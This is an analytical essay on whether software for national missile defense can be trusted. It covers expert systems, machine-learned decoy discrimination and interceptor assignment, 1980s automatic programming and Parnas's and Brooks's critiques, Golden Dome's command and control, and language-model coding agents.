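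A member of the audience asked the panel to name expert systems from the past five years, other than R1, that were successful in daily use. "I don't see any," he said. John McDermott listed several but admitted that he was not directly involved with them and did not know how much money they saved. He was surer that DEC had four or five more in use. Three years later, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) still described its system as one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation. Parnas exaggerated only slightly when he said that everyone cited the same example.

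John McDermott was more relaxed than the others about mistakes. He said that an expert system could at most be expected to perform as well as the experts, who make mistakes themselves, and that its builders would be delighted with substantially less. He expected customers who had hoped for perfection to adjust once they understood the technology. Customers can adjust when errors do little harm and occur one at a time, which would not be the case in a missile attack.

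Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, said that in his earlier job at a Navy electronics command he had looked at practically every project involving computer technology, and every one had run into trouble. Conventional software was risky too, so expert systems did not look reckless by comparison.

### What DARPA's battle management systems achieved

DARPA went on to build expert systems for battle management, though for the Navy and not for missile defense. Roland and Shiman judge that this part of Strategic Computing succeeded. The first system, FRESH, monitored the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped the fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor decide which to send where. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff 15 hours.

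Its developers had advantages that SDI would have lacked. According to the Good Science Project's account of the programme, they set up a test room near the headquarters that received the same data as the staff, and experienced officers tried each version and suggested improvements. The developers could learn from real experts and check the program against real cases every day. Officers could ignore the program's advice if they disagreed with it.

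Another system, the Combat Action Team, went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. It impressed the Navy enough to go on a six-month tour, but it could not run in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they could not see the classified knowledge base they were supposed to be improving. They guessed what kind of information it would hold, made up data, and twice a year sent a new version to a Navy laboratory, which put in the real information. The laboratory removed the classified information before returning the program. This worked fairly well because the Navy knew the real facts and could test the program against them. Builders of a missile defense would also have had to make up data about the enemy's decoys, but nobody on their side could have replaced it with real data.

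The closest thing to an expert system in combat was the Pilot's Associate, a planned electronic crew member for fighter aircraft. It combined five expert systems, which assessed the situation, planned the mission, chose tactics, watched for faults in the aircraft and communicated with the pilot. In a demonstration in March 1988 it handled a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. Faster computers were likely to close that gap, but other problems were harder. According to the Good Science Project, the expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice because each had its own objective, and the team had to invent a way to infer what the pilot wanted. The program also could not recognise certain enemy manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. The project ended without putting a system into service.

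In 1991 Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, two Air Force officers who had worked on the Pilot's Associate, listed the technology they had found missing. The list included verification and validation of knowledge-based systems, which they wrote was "lacking techniques" and "quickly becoming a program issue". They were writing six years after Parnas's essays, about a project that could test its software in a simulator and would have had a pilot to overrule it.

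DARPA had also paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose expert systems that engineers could fill with the knowledge for any task. Roland and Shiman call the results disappointing. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut off further support, argued that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for particular problems, not to a general principle of intelligence. Parnas had said something similar about the best work in AI-1. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1992 that the field still had no precise theory of which problems rule-based systems could solve, and no method of organising their knowledge so that they could grow much larger and remain intelligible. Without such a method, a battle management system with tens of thousands of rules might have lost the readability that made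 rules attractive.

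## Machine learning in missile defense decisions

Machine learning is a way around the shortage of experts. Engineers collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and let a training program adjust the numbers in a formula until the formula's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody has to explain how to tell a warhead from a decoy, but somebody has to supply the examples, and the most important ones in missile defense are the enemy's own warheads and decoys.

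### How a program learns to recognise a warhead

Suppose engineers fly several hundred of their own warheads and balloon decoys past their sensors. They record how fast each object cools, in degrees a minute, and how far it wobbles as it spins, in degrees. The warheads typically cool by 1 degree a minute and wobble by 2 degrees, while the balloons cool by 6 and wobble by 5. The training program starts with arbitrary weights for the two measurements and changes them a little at a time in whatever direction reduces its errors. With these invented figures, it might settle on this formula:

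score = 7 − (2 × cooling) − (0.2 × wobble)

A standard conversion, 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>), turns the score into a probability that the object is a warhead. A typical warhead's score of 4.6 gives 99 percent, and a typical balloon's score of −6 gives about 0.25 percent. Cooling separates the examples so well that wobble gets very little weight.

If the enemy puts heaters in its balloons, as in the expert system example, they cool by only 1 degree a minute. They still wobble by 5 degrees, which could help distinguish them from warheads, but the formula gives wobble very little weight. Each heated balloon scores 4, and the program gives a 98 percent probability that it is a warhead. The enemy could also hide a real warhead inside an unheated balloon. The sensors would measure the balloon's surface cooling by 6 degrees a minute. Even if the wobble stayed at 2 degrees, the program would give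 about a 0.5 percent probability that the object was a warhead, and the defense would let it through. More tests with the engineers' own warheads and balloons would not reveal either problem, because the program classifies those almost perfectly.

If the engineers learned about the heaters in time, they could add heated balloons to the examples and retrain the program, which would then rely more on wobble. But retraining changes the weights that the program applies to every object, whereas the sixth rule in the expert system changed the label only for objects that met its conditions. So the engineers would have to recheck the familiar objects as well.

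A formula with three numbers is easy to read. For radar signals or infrared images, however, engineers would more likely use a neural network, which passes the measurements through many layers of such formulas and may contain millions of weights. Engineers can print out every weight, but no single weight represents a statement such as "heavy objects cool slowly". A physicist could find the weak step in an expert system's explanation, but would have no similar explanation to read for the network.

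Parnas's point about continuity still matters for neural networks, even though their scores usually vary continuously with the inputs. This continuity would help testers if the scores always varied gently, but researchers have often made image classifiers change their answers by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

Learning has advantages. A network of fixed size does about the same amount of arithmetic for every object, so engineers can predict how long it will take, which helps with the deadlines Parnas worried about. It can also detect combinations of small differences that no physicist would think to put in a rule. Engineers can train it on thousands of simulated decoys with different shapes, coatings and heaters, far more than anyone could write rules for. This is probably the best preparation for unexpected decoys, though it covers only the kinds of variation the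 simulation's designers included.

Engineers could also make the program flag anything unlike its examples. In the invented case, no training object combined slow cooling with a large wobble, so a simple check would pick out the heated balloon. The defense would still have to decide whether to shoot. If it shot at everything unfamiliar, the enemy could make all its decoys unfamiliar and use up the interceptors. If the warhead in the balloon also wobbled like an ordinary decoy, its measurements would match a decoy's, and no program or person could tell the two apart without another kind of sensor.

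### A program that learned to assign interceptors

The idea of training a program to manage a missile defense is older than SDI. Callero's doctoral thesis, *An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes* (1967), described a program that learned to assign interceptors to incoming missiles. Stanford's AI project issued it as Memo 58. ARPA (now DARPA) paid for part of the work, and Edward Feigenbaum, later a leading promoter of expert systems, directed it. Callero did not address discrimination, the problem of telling missiles from decoys. He assumed that the tracking system had already done this and would report where each missile was heading.

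The program divided the battle into short periods. In each period, it listed the possible ways to assign interceptors to the missiles in view and calculated a penalty for each assignment as a weighted sum of 19 measurements. These included the number of attack routes left without cover, the number of launch sites that had used half their interceptors, and the expected damage from missiles that the defense would have no further chance to hit. The program chose the assignment with the lowest penalty.

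Training changed the weights whenever the program's choice differed from a preferred one. A simplified case has two measurements, sites emptied and expected damage, each with a weight of 1. The program's choice empties two sites and leaves an expected damage of 1, for a penalty of 3. The preferred assignment empties one site and leaves an expected damage of 3, for a penalty of 4, so the program picks the first. Callero's method divides each measurement for the program's choice by the matching one for the preferred assignment, which gives 2 for sites and one third for damage. It multiplies the old weights by these ratios and moves the weights part of the way towards the results. Moving halfway gives weights of 1.5 for sites and 0.67 for damage. The penalty is then 3.67 for the program's original choice and 3.5 for the preferred assignment, so the program would now pick the preferred one.

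At first the program found the preferred assignment itself by looking one period ahead, but the weights swung back and forth and its performance got worse. Callero switched to smaller training attacks and shorter steps, but some of the instability remained, so he began supplying the preferred assignments himself. He acknowledged that a program trained this way can do only as well as the person who supplies the answers, and noted that missile defense had no recognised experts. Learning made the human's job easier, because Callero had to judge particular situations instead of stating general rules, but he still had to judge a kind of battle that nobody had fought.

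The program also could not learn about anything its measurements left out. It kept using up the interceptors that covered an attack route until only one remained, and changing the weights could not correct this. Callero found the cause himself and added two measurements that penalised taking interceptors from the only site covering a route.

In one test, 56 missiles attacked 17 targets, and Callero assumed that every interceptor would hit. A simple policy of firing whenever possible lost 37.5 percent of the value that the attack could have destroyed. The program lost 25 percent with its starting weights and 12.5 percent after training. Half of the improvement came from the measurements Callero chose at the start, and the rest came from training and the measurements he added later. He considered the final result essentially optimal, partly because nine missiles attacked one of the two lost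 targets and the defense had only eight chances to stop them. When he allowed interceptors to miss, the results varied more from run to run.

These are good results, but the tests used the same map of targets and launch sites as the training, so they did not show how the program would handle an unfamiliar attack. Callero wrote that in a real war the program's performance would be "critically dependent" on how well the training had reflected that particular attack, unless the program could adjust itself during the battle. He left that possibility for later research.

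His program was also much easier to understand than a neural network, because each of its 19 weights applied to a named measurement. The largest weight, for example, applied to damage from missiles that the defense would not get a second chance to hit. Callero could see that it had much the same effect as a rule he had written separately, which made the program engage a missile before the last chances to hit it ran out. This learned program was readable because a person had already reduced the battle to 19 meaningful quantities, and for decoys, finding such quantities is most of the difficulty.

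### Learning compared with ordinary optimisation

Assigning interceptors is also a standard problem for optimisation algorithms, which search for the assignment with the least expected damage. Callero calculated that 12 missiles with four options each give about 16.8 million combinations, but only 8,192 need checking if the missiles split into two independent groups of six. A modern computer could check all 16.8 million in seconds, but 50 missiles would give about 10<sup>30</sup>. Optimisation algorithms avoid checking every combination by ruling out large sets of them at once. Many can also calculate how far their answer might be from the best one, which a learned policy normally cannot do.

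A learned policy could still do better at saving interceptors for later, because it is trained on examples of what tends to come next. An optimiser needs someone to state the probabilities of future attacks, and Callero thought this ruled out the usual mathematical methods. But his training attacks also contained guesses about the enemy, and these are harder to inspect than stated probabilities. He compared his program only with firing whenever possible, so his results do not show that learning was better than optimisation.

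OptTek's *MDA*, an undated page from a software company, describes a prototype that combines machine learning with optimisation to advise air and missile defense commanders. Models trained on simulated battles estimate the chance that each weapon will destroy each target, and an optimiser then recommends assignments. The company gives no figures for how well the prototype works. Separating the two parts is sensible because engineers can check the optimiser on its own, but its recommendations still depend on the models' estimates.

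The same is true if a learned classifier supplies the probability that each object is a warhead. Suppose the defense has two interceptors, each with a 75 percent chance of hitting, and two objects, A and B, are falling towards targets worth 10 points each. The classifier gives a 90 percent probability that A is a warhead and 10 percent for B. Firing both interceptors at A leaves an expected loss of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.5 for firing one at each, so the optimiser sends both to A. If A is actually a heated balloon and B is a warhead inside an ordinary one, the defense loses all 10 points, even though the optimiser correctly solved the problem it was given. Firing one at each would have reduced the expected loss to 2.5.

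### Parnas on learning programs

Some of Parnas's 1985 objections are weaker against machine learning. Engineers can label their own test objects without an expert, because they know which ones were warheads. His argument that AI had no general technique is much less convincing now that engineers use similar training methods for speech, images and text. His complaint that nobody knows when the program will fail still applies, and may be more serious for machine learning, because there is often no faulty rule to find after a failure.

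In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) extended his criticism to programs that learn. He wrote that building one can seem easier than analysing the problem, but that it may make mistakes because its experience was incomplete or biased, and may fail in unusual situations.

He illustrated the danger with a box that a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built in about 1964 to play penny matching. In this game two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. The box beat the students consistently. It only remembered its opponent's past moves and assumed that the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could defeat it. An enemy's decoy designers could likewise defeat the defender's program without seeing its weights if they could guess which differences it had learned to use.

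Parnas was an examiner for a 1967 thesis on a program that answered questions about drawings, and when he tried the program, he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer who had supervised the work, replied that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users." A missile defense has to be designed for antagonists because the attacker chooses much of what its sensors detect.

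Parnas did accept rules of thumb, or "heuristics", for choosing among solutions that all meet the specification and for speeding up a search that will find a solution if there is one. In slides for a talk in Montreal, Parnas (2018) turned this into a commandment to use heuristics only when the correctness of the results does not depend on them. He counted machine learning as heuristic, so the same test applies to it.

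Discrimination fails this test, because an object either is a warhead or is not. Weapon assignment comes closer to passing, because ordinary code can list the physically possible assignments, as Callero's did, and a learned formula can choose among them. The formula could still waste the interceptors by choosing a bad assignment from that list. To satisfy Parnas, the code would also have to reject any assignment that was not good enough, and someone would have to define "good enough" for attacks nobody has seen.

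The essay is less convincing about what machine learning can achieve. Parnas wrote that neural networks can perform simple tasks, but that conventional programs are generally more efficient and that several experiments had found conventional mathematical algorithms to be better. This was already a poor description of image and speech recognition in 2017, and it is wrong about those fields now. But a program can perform very well on average without anyone being able to tell when it will fail. Parnas made this point too, warning that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people come to depend on them.

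Replying to a reader's letter about the essay, in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Parnas repeated that he would not expect to be able to trust a program whose designers had relied on AI methods instead of "solid mathematical models". In *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software*, the abstract of a talk to software engineers, Parnas (2025) went further and said that AI software always has been and always will be untrustworthy. The abstract does not mention language models. It proposes requiring the same set of properties from all critical computer systems, whether or not they are called AI.

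Calling AI "always" untrustworthy is hard to justify unless AI is defined as programs that nobody can show to be correct. Under that definition, the claim does not cover a learned program that someone later manages to check. The 2017 essay was more careful. It allowed that the label "AI" might be "concealing a sound mechanism" and advised people to ask what the mechanism was.

### What AI is meant to do in Golden Dome

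The question is practical again because the United States is building another national missile defense. President Donald Trump ordered the programme, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. It would connect existing and new sensors and weapons, including interceptors in orbit. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), its projected budget is $180 billion, though independent organisations have estimated it could cost over $1 trillion.

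General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has called its command and control system the "secret sauce". His office has set up a consortium of nine companies to guide the network's development. The Pentagon has not published the design. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said it relied on "disaggregation" and on connecting things differently. This may resemble the loosely connected defense that the Eastport Study Group wanted in 1985, but he gave too little detail to tell.

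Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in the system's command and control. In that role, AI might advise a commander by pointing out threats and recommending responses, assign interceptors to targets, or fire the interceptors without human approval.

Guetlein's public remarks are compatible with all of these. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes him as saying on 14 September that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop", and that "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. He was speaking of automation, which need not involve AI. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, expect the system to decide within seconds which interceptor to use against which missile and which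 apparent launches are decoys or debris, "with no time for a human decision on each shot".

Most of the people Gozzo interviewed in 1985 described nearly the same arrangement, in which a person would take part in decisions in peacetime and the machine would decide in a crisis. This arrangement makes sense for a single missile, when someone may have time to review a recommendation and reject it. But peacetime practice would teach operators mainly about small attacks and familiar objects. The system would operate with the least human control in a large attack, when it would also be most likely to encounter decoys that nobody had seen before.

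The first two large tests, one of them in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, concentrated on the software. Gibson said they were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to put more stress on the test ranges than ever before. Guetlein called the tests very promising but gave few details. DefenseScoop's report did not give hit rates or the number of targets, or mention decoys or the use of AI. The tests may have shown that the parts can exchange data, which is a real achievement for such a complicated system, but too little has been published to judge how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

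Gibson said his office wanted to "learn where failure is" and planned bigger and more complex tests over the following year. As of August, Congress had not yet approved the money these tests depended on. It is also unclear how much independent scrutiny the tests will get. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had decided to shut the Pentagon office that independently oversees weapons testing. Sources said the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome's tests was part of the reason.

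## Automatic programming from specifications

Many of the people Gozzo interviewed hoped SDI could use automatic programming, in which a person states precisely what a program should achieve and a computer works out how to achieve it.

The leading method was transformation. A transformation system rewrites the specification piece by piece, replacing descriptions of the result with instructions for computing it, until only instructions are left. If every step preserves the meaning, the finished program does what the specification requires, so the method could give some grounds for trusting the code as well as a faster way to write it.

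### One specification, step by step

Suppose a weapon needs a routine that picks its next target. An engineer writes this specification:

*Return an unassigned target such that no other unassigned target is nearer to the weapon.*

The specification describes the right answer but gives no method for finding it. A real system would need the specification in a formal notation. The derivation that follows is invented, but it uses the kinds of steps that researchers described at the time.

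The engineer first tries the specification on small cases. When targets are at 400, 700 and 900 kilometres and the nearest is already assigned, the specification correctly selects the one at 700. When every target is already assigned, the specification gives no answer. The system can detect this gap, but a person has to decide what the weapon should do, so the engineer adds that the routine should return "none" in that case. If two targets are equally near, the engineer lets the program return either.

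A computer could apply the specification directly by comparing every target with every other. For 100,000 objects that means ten billion comparisons, which would take nearly three hours at a million a second. The engineer therefore selects a transformation rule. Each rule has a pattern to look for, a replacement, and a condition that must hold. The pattern of this one is a request for the member of a set with the smallest value of some quantity. The replacement is a loop that goes through the set once and remembers the best member so far. The condition is that the set is finite and its values can be put in order. The system finds the pattern, checks the condition and produces this:

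```
best = none
for each target t:
    if t is unassigned and (best is none or t is nearer than best):
        best = t
return best
```

The loop makes about 100,000 comparisons, which takes about a tenth of a second. That may still be too slow if 1,000 weapons need targets at once, so the engineer has to choose a better way to store the targets. A separate list of unassigned targets would shorten the search if most targets already had weapons assigned to them. A grid that divided space into cells would let the program search only the nearby cells, but the program would have to keep moving targets between cells as they flew. The best choice depends on what the rest of the software does with the targets. If the engineer chooses the separate list, the system finds every place in the software that assigns or releases a target and adds an instruction there to update the list, which people easily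 get wrong when they do it by hand.

The system can make most of the remaining simplifications without help. It removes the test for unassigned targets, because every target on the new list is unassigned. It also compares the squares of the distances, which gives the same result without calculating square roots. An ordinary compiler then translates the program into machine code.

The rules themselves can be wrong. If the computer stores distances in metres as 32-bit whole numbers, the largest it can hold is about 2.1 billion, so the square of any distance over about 46 kilometres is too big to store. The squaring rule therefore needs a condition on the size of the numbers, or it would put the same error into every program that used it.

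Suppose the engineer realises that the nearest target is not always the most urgent, and changes the specification to select the one that will strike soonest. If the system has recorded the earlier steps, it can replay them. The loop and the separate list still work, but the squaring step no longer applies, and someone has to guide the system in deriving a new calculation for the time of impact.

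### The case for transformation

In *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (1983), Green, Luckham and colleagues gave the Air Force a 15-year plan for developing software this way. The plan was meant for weapons or command and control programs of more than a million instructions, which took over a hundred programmers several years to write and at least another decade to maintain. They wrote that hardware performance had risen a thousandfold in 15 to 20 years, while software development had improved far less than tenfold.

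Green and colleagues blamed the practice of maintaining finished code. To make a program fast, programmers make one part rely on facts about another, as the separate list of targets does. They rarely record why, so later programmers have to change code with dependencies they cannot see. Green and colleagues wanted a computerised assistant to record every decision and the reason for it. Engineers would then change the specification and replay the derivation instead of patching the code.

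Green and colleagues expected testing to disappear as a separate activity. Provided the transformations were proved correct, the derivation would ensure that the code matched the specification, and engineers would spend the time they saved on checking the specification itself. Green and colleagues thought the specification, as the first formal description of a system, would usually be wrong. The assistant could help by running it on test cases, paraphrasing it in English, or working out how it would behave for a whole class of cases at once, but only the users could judge whether it matched what they wanted.

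The plan deliberately left out fully automatic programming. Green and colleagues thought people would have to keep making the main design decisions because one choice often changes which others are best, nobody had good ways to compare the options, and little was known about the order in which to consider them. They also left out translating ordinary English into a formal specification, which language models can now attempt.

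One of Green's co-authors, Robert Balzer, led a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) defined the subject as more than an automatic compiler. Programmers also needed ways to obtain the specification, check that it was the intended one, and translate it interactively into a form that a compiler could handle.

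His group had designed a specification language called Gist, which borrowed useful features from English. Feather (1984) wrote in *Specification and Transformation* that a user could refer to "the last message I received" without specifying how the program should keep track of messages, or could forbid the program to send anyone the same message twice. The designers had made no allowance for turning such statements into efficient code. Feather acknowledged that bringing the language as close as possible to what people meant had left the widest possible gap between the specification and the program.

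Feather called closing that gap automated but not automatic, and did not expect this to change soon except for trivial specifications. Better AI could remove some of the obstacles he listed, such as missing techniques and automatic simplifiers that could not tidy up everything. But he also observed that people discover things while implementing a specification that make them want to change it, and someone must still decide whether such a change is right, however capable the tools are.

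### What the systems had produced

By the mid-1980s, transformation systems had written real programs, but on a small scale compared with SDI. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes an early system, DEDALUS, which had more than a hundred rules and produced programs for tasks such as processing lists and arrays.

The Kestrel Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto where Green led the work, went further with a system called CHI. HOPL's *CHI*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, reprints extracts from a 1985 paper by Smith and other Kestrel researchers. They reported that specifications in CHI's language were typically five to ten times shorter than the equivalent programs in Lisp, a standard language for AI. CHI could choose whether to store each set in a program as a list, a table or a string of bits, depending on how the program used it.

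The researchers rewrote CHI's compiler for transformation rules as a set of such rules, and CHI compiled it. Adding rules sometimes let the compiler produce a faster version of itself. The company Reasoning Systems turned these ideas into a commercial product, REFINE, which was in daily use by 1985. Its developers built REFINE using only REFINE itself.

These were substantial achievements, but the examples in the Kestrel paper were mostly tools for programmers, including a compiler, a parser generator and an assistant for managing software projects. Their designers knew the subject thoroughly, and no enemy was trying to defeat the result. Barstow, in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984), argued that to handle serious problems, an automatic programming system needed knowledge of the task at least as much as knowledge of programming. He reached this view partly by studying software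 that interprets measurements from oil wells. A system for writing battle management software would likewise have needed extensive knowledge of sensors, orbits and decoys.

The Air Force took up the 1983 plan. In *The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (1987), Benner and White reported that the Air Force had begun the first of three rounds of contracts. Green and colleagues had allowed three to five years for their short-term goals, but in a 1992 review, Chase and Reubenstein of the MITRE Corporation reported that the project had only just finished its first research phase. Even a successful project on that schedule would have come too late to write the early SDI software.

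### Parnas on the higher-level language

Throughout his career, Parnas had heard people call automatic programming the solution to the software problem. The oldest paper he knew on the subject dated from the 1940s. In it, Saul Gorn of the Aberdeen Proving Ground concluded that automatic programming was feasible. Programmers then punched the holes in paper tape themselves, and Gorn proposed that they write a short code, such as CLA, and let the computer punch the holes. Programmers now call such a system an assembler. People later used the term "automatic programming" for FORTRAN and ALGOL, whose compilers turn formulas and loops into machine instructions. Parnas concluded that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

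Parnas's history is largely right. Novak's university class notes, *Automatic Programming*, also record that people once applied the term to assemblers and compilers, and that "automatic" has meant more automatic than current practice. But "always" is too strong, because Manna and Waldinger's specifications stated the purpose of a program without giving any hint of the algorithm, the step-by-step method for achieving it. Parnas could have called their notation a very high-level language, but then his claim would be true by definition and would no longer show that the gains must be small. More recently, readers of *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, an essay on AI coding tools, made the same argument, objecting that any good unambiguous specification language becomes "just another programming language".

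Parnas argued that if the specification describes an algorithm, writing it is already programming, and little has changed. If it does not, he said, the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient", which is unacceptable in a system with limited computing power and absolute deadlines. In the target example, applying the specification directly takes ten billion comparisons, while the program derived from it takes 100,000.

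This was a fair objection to a system that would find the program without help, which is what Parnas described. It is weaker against the proposal by Green and colleagues, who agreed that a machine could not yet turn a high-level specification into production-quality code and therefore kept people in the process. But an SDI battle management program has to finish on time even in the worst case, and they had no ready way to ensure this. Their plan listed advice on worst-case performance among its medium-term goals, for the late 1980s or early 1990s.

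The inefficiency was mainly a limit of the technology. Database systems already accepted requests in SQL, which lets a user describe the data wanted and leaves the system to choose how to find it. The Kestrel researchers believed that a machine searching among many possible designs could often find a better one than a person would. Engineers can also measure and analyse the speed of derived code like that of any other code. A theoretical limit remains, because a user of a sufficiently expressive language can specify things no program can do. The Kestrel researchers acknowledged that a user could write a specification in CHI's language for the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. No system can therefore implement every specification, but this does not rule out a system that handles the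 specifications engineers need.

Parnas's remaining objection, which did not depend on the machines of 1985, was that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, so the effect on reliability was not yet clear. Gist's developers had found much the same. Swartout, a member of Balzer's group, wrote in *GIST English Generator* (1982) that Gist specifications, like those in all other formal languages, were unreadable. He built a program that paraphrased them in English, and Feather reported that even experienced users found it helpful for locating errors. Feather also thought that tools could narrow the gap between what people have in mind and any formal statement of it, but never close it.

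In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to rebuild one of the Navy's real-time programs to show that academic methods worked. His team showed that it could write complete and precise requirements for military software, but found it hard to decide what the requirements should be. Engineers who had not built a similar system before often could not make those decisions until they had one to try out. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985.

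Shorter specifications should still help. If CHI's ratio held for SDI, the Fletcher panel's 10 million lines would shrink to between one and two million lines of specification. That assumption is generous, because the Kestrel researchers based the ratio on their own system's code. At one error per thousand lines, the rate telephone engineers gave for new software, the specification would contain 1,000 to 2,000 errors instead of 10,000. Engineers would have far less to check and could correct errors more easily. But one to two million lines is still much more than any one person could understand, and a single error about how to recognise a warhead could be fatal. Parnas added that nobody had the information to write a specification for SDI that people could trust, so he thought automatic programming would be "no help at all".

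### Brooks on the hard part of software

A year later, Frederick Brooks of the University of North Carolina made a more general argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties come from working out what data the program needs, what it should do in each situation, and how its parts should interact. Accidental difficulties come from expressing those decisions in a programming language and making the program run on a particular machine. In the target example, deciding which target a weapon should attack is essential, while writing the loop is accidental.

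Brooks thought that earlier advances, such as high-level languages, had mostly removed accidental difficulties. If these now made up less than nine tenths of the work, even eliminating them could not make programmers ten times as productive. For example, suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent deciding what the program should do and 40 spent coding. A tool that makes the coding ten times faster saves 36 days, which makes the whole project only about 1.6 times faster. Brooks predicted that no single development within the next decade would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity.

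He applied this argument to AI, quoting Parnas's criticism of the field and agreeing with it completely. He wrote that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying ...", so he did not expect advances in areas such as speech or image recognition to make much difference to programmers.

He was more hopeful about expert systems. He imagined an adviser that would suggest causes for a fault and tests to run, and that would become more specific as engineers added rules about the program's structure. He thought its greatest contribution would be to give inexperienced programmers the knowledge of the best ones, which was valuable because the gap between good and average practice was so wide. But building it would first require finding experts who understood why they did things, then turning their knowledge into rules.

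Brooks accepted Parnas's description of automatic programming but noted exceptions. Programs that generate sorting routines worked well, and some systems could solve differential equations from a statement of the problem. In such cases a few numbers describe the problem, many methods of solving it are known, and extensive analysis has produced rules for choosing between them. Brooks found it hard to imagine how the approach could extend to ordinary software. CHI's parser generator fits his exceptions, since the theory of parsing was already well developed. Parts of battle management might have fitted too, such as calculating the path of an object in free fall, but telling warheads from decoys did not.

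Brooks's argument depends on how much of the work is accidental, which he judged rather than measured. It also assumes that the machine only helps express a design. A machine that could propose designs, find contradictions in them and flag cases nobody had considered would also help with the essential work. Green and colleagues had planned for some of this, since their assistant was supposed to detect inconsistent and missing requirements. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against a fast code generator than against everything the transformation researchers hoped to build.

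The practical advice in *No Silver Bullet* bears on whether anyone could build SDI software, though the paper does not discuss that question. Brooks thought customers could not specify a modern program completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it. He recommended building prototypes quickly and growing the program a little at a time as people used it. Transformation tools would have suited this approach, because engineers could have changed the specification after each trial and replayed the derivation. But SDI's engineers could have tried each version only on simulated attacks.

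## Language models as authors of safety-critical code

Engineers can now get a program by describing it in ordinary English, rather than a formal notation, to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code. On its own, the model only produces text. A coding agent is a language model with tools for changing files, running programs and reading the results. It runs until the model's output indicates that the job is done.

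### How a coding agent works

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on writing control programs for a small microcontroller. In the easiest task, the program controls a pump that fills a tank. The pump must turn on when the level drops below 30 and off when it rises above 80. Between those levels, it must stay on or off as it was. It must also stop if a reading is garbled or no new reading arrives for a second.

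An agent might start with a program that turns the pump on below 30 and off at every other level. It then writes three tests, with the level at 20, at 50 while the tank is filling, and at 90. The test at 50 fails because the program has stopped the pump when it should still be running. The agent reads the error message, adds a variable that remembers whether the pump was on, and runs the tests again. They all pass. Next it runs the program against a simulated tank and cuts off the readings. The pump keeps running, so the agent adds a timer. When that works too, it submits the program, and the researchers run tests that the agent has never seen.

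If the agent had tested only 20 and 90, its first version would have passed, and it would have submitted a program that never filled the tank much above 30. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that incomplete tests easily produce false successes like this.

### Comparison with the automatic programming of the 1980s

Coding agents overcome one of Parnas's objections to automatic programming. The request for the pump program describes behaviour but gives no algorithm, so by his reasoning the resulting program should be hopelessly inefficient. It usually isn't, because the model was trained on a great deal of code that people wrote to run fast. A current model asked to find the nearest unassigned target would normally write the single loop from the earlier example straight away. His other objection, that people also make mistakes in specifications, still stands.

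However, a language model's code is likely to fit the request but is not guaranteed to, whereas a transformation system that applied correct rules always produced a program that matched its specification. The agent therefore has to verify the code afterwards, usually with tests, though models can now also write proofs for a machine to check. Coding agents can hardly work without testing, which Green and colleagues expected to disappear as a separate activity.

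Agents therefore do best when they can test a program against a realistic simulation. A water tank is easy to simulate because engineers know how water and pumps behave. An agent could revise its program until it stopped every warhead in a simulated missile attack, but the program could still fail in a real attack that used a decoy the simulation's designers had left out.

Changing the program later also works differently, because there is no derivation to replay. An agent can edit its existing program when the request changes, but if it starts over, it may write a different one. For this reason, García-Carrasco and colleagues ran every task three times, even though their simulators always gave the same response to the same input.

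### What the current figures measure

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) took its headline figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. According to the filing, each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

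FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures quality more directly. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading is meant to judge whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the change must pass tests the agent has not seen and meet the maintainers' own criteria, such as following the project's conventions and not breaking anything that already worked. On version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

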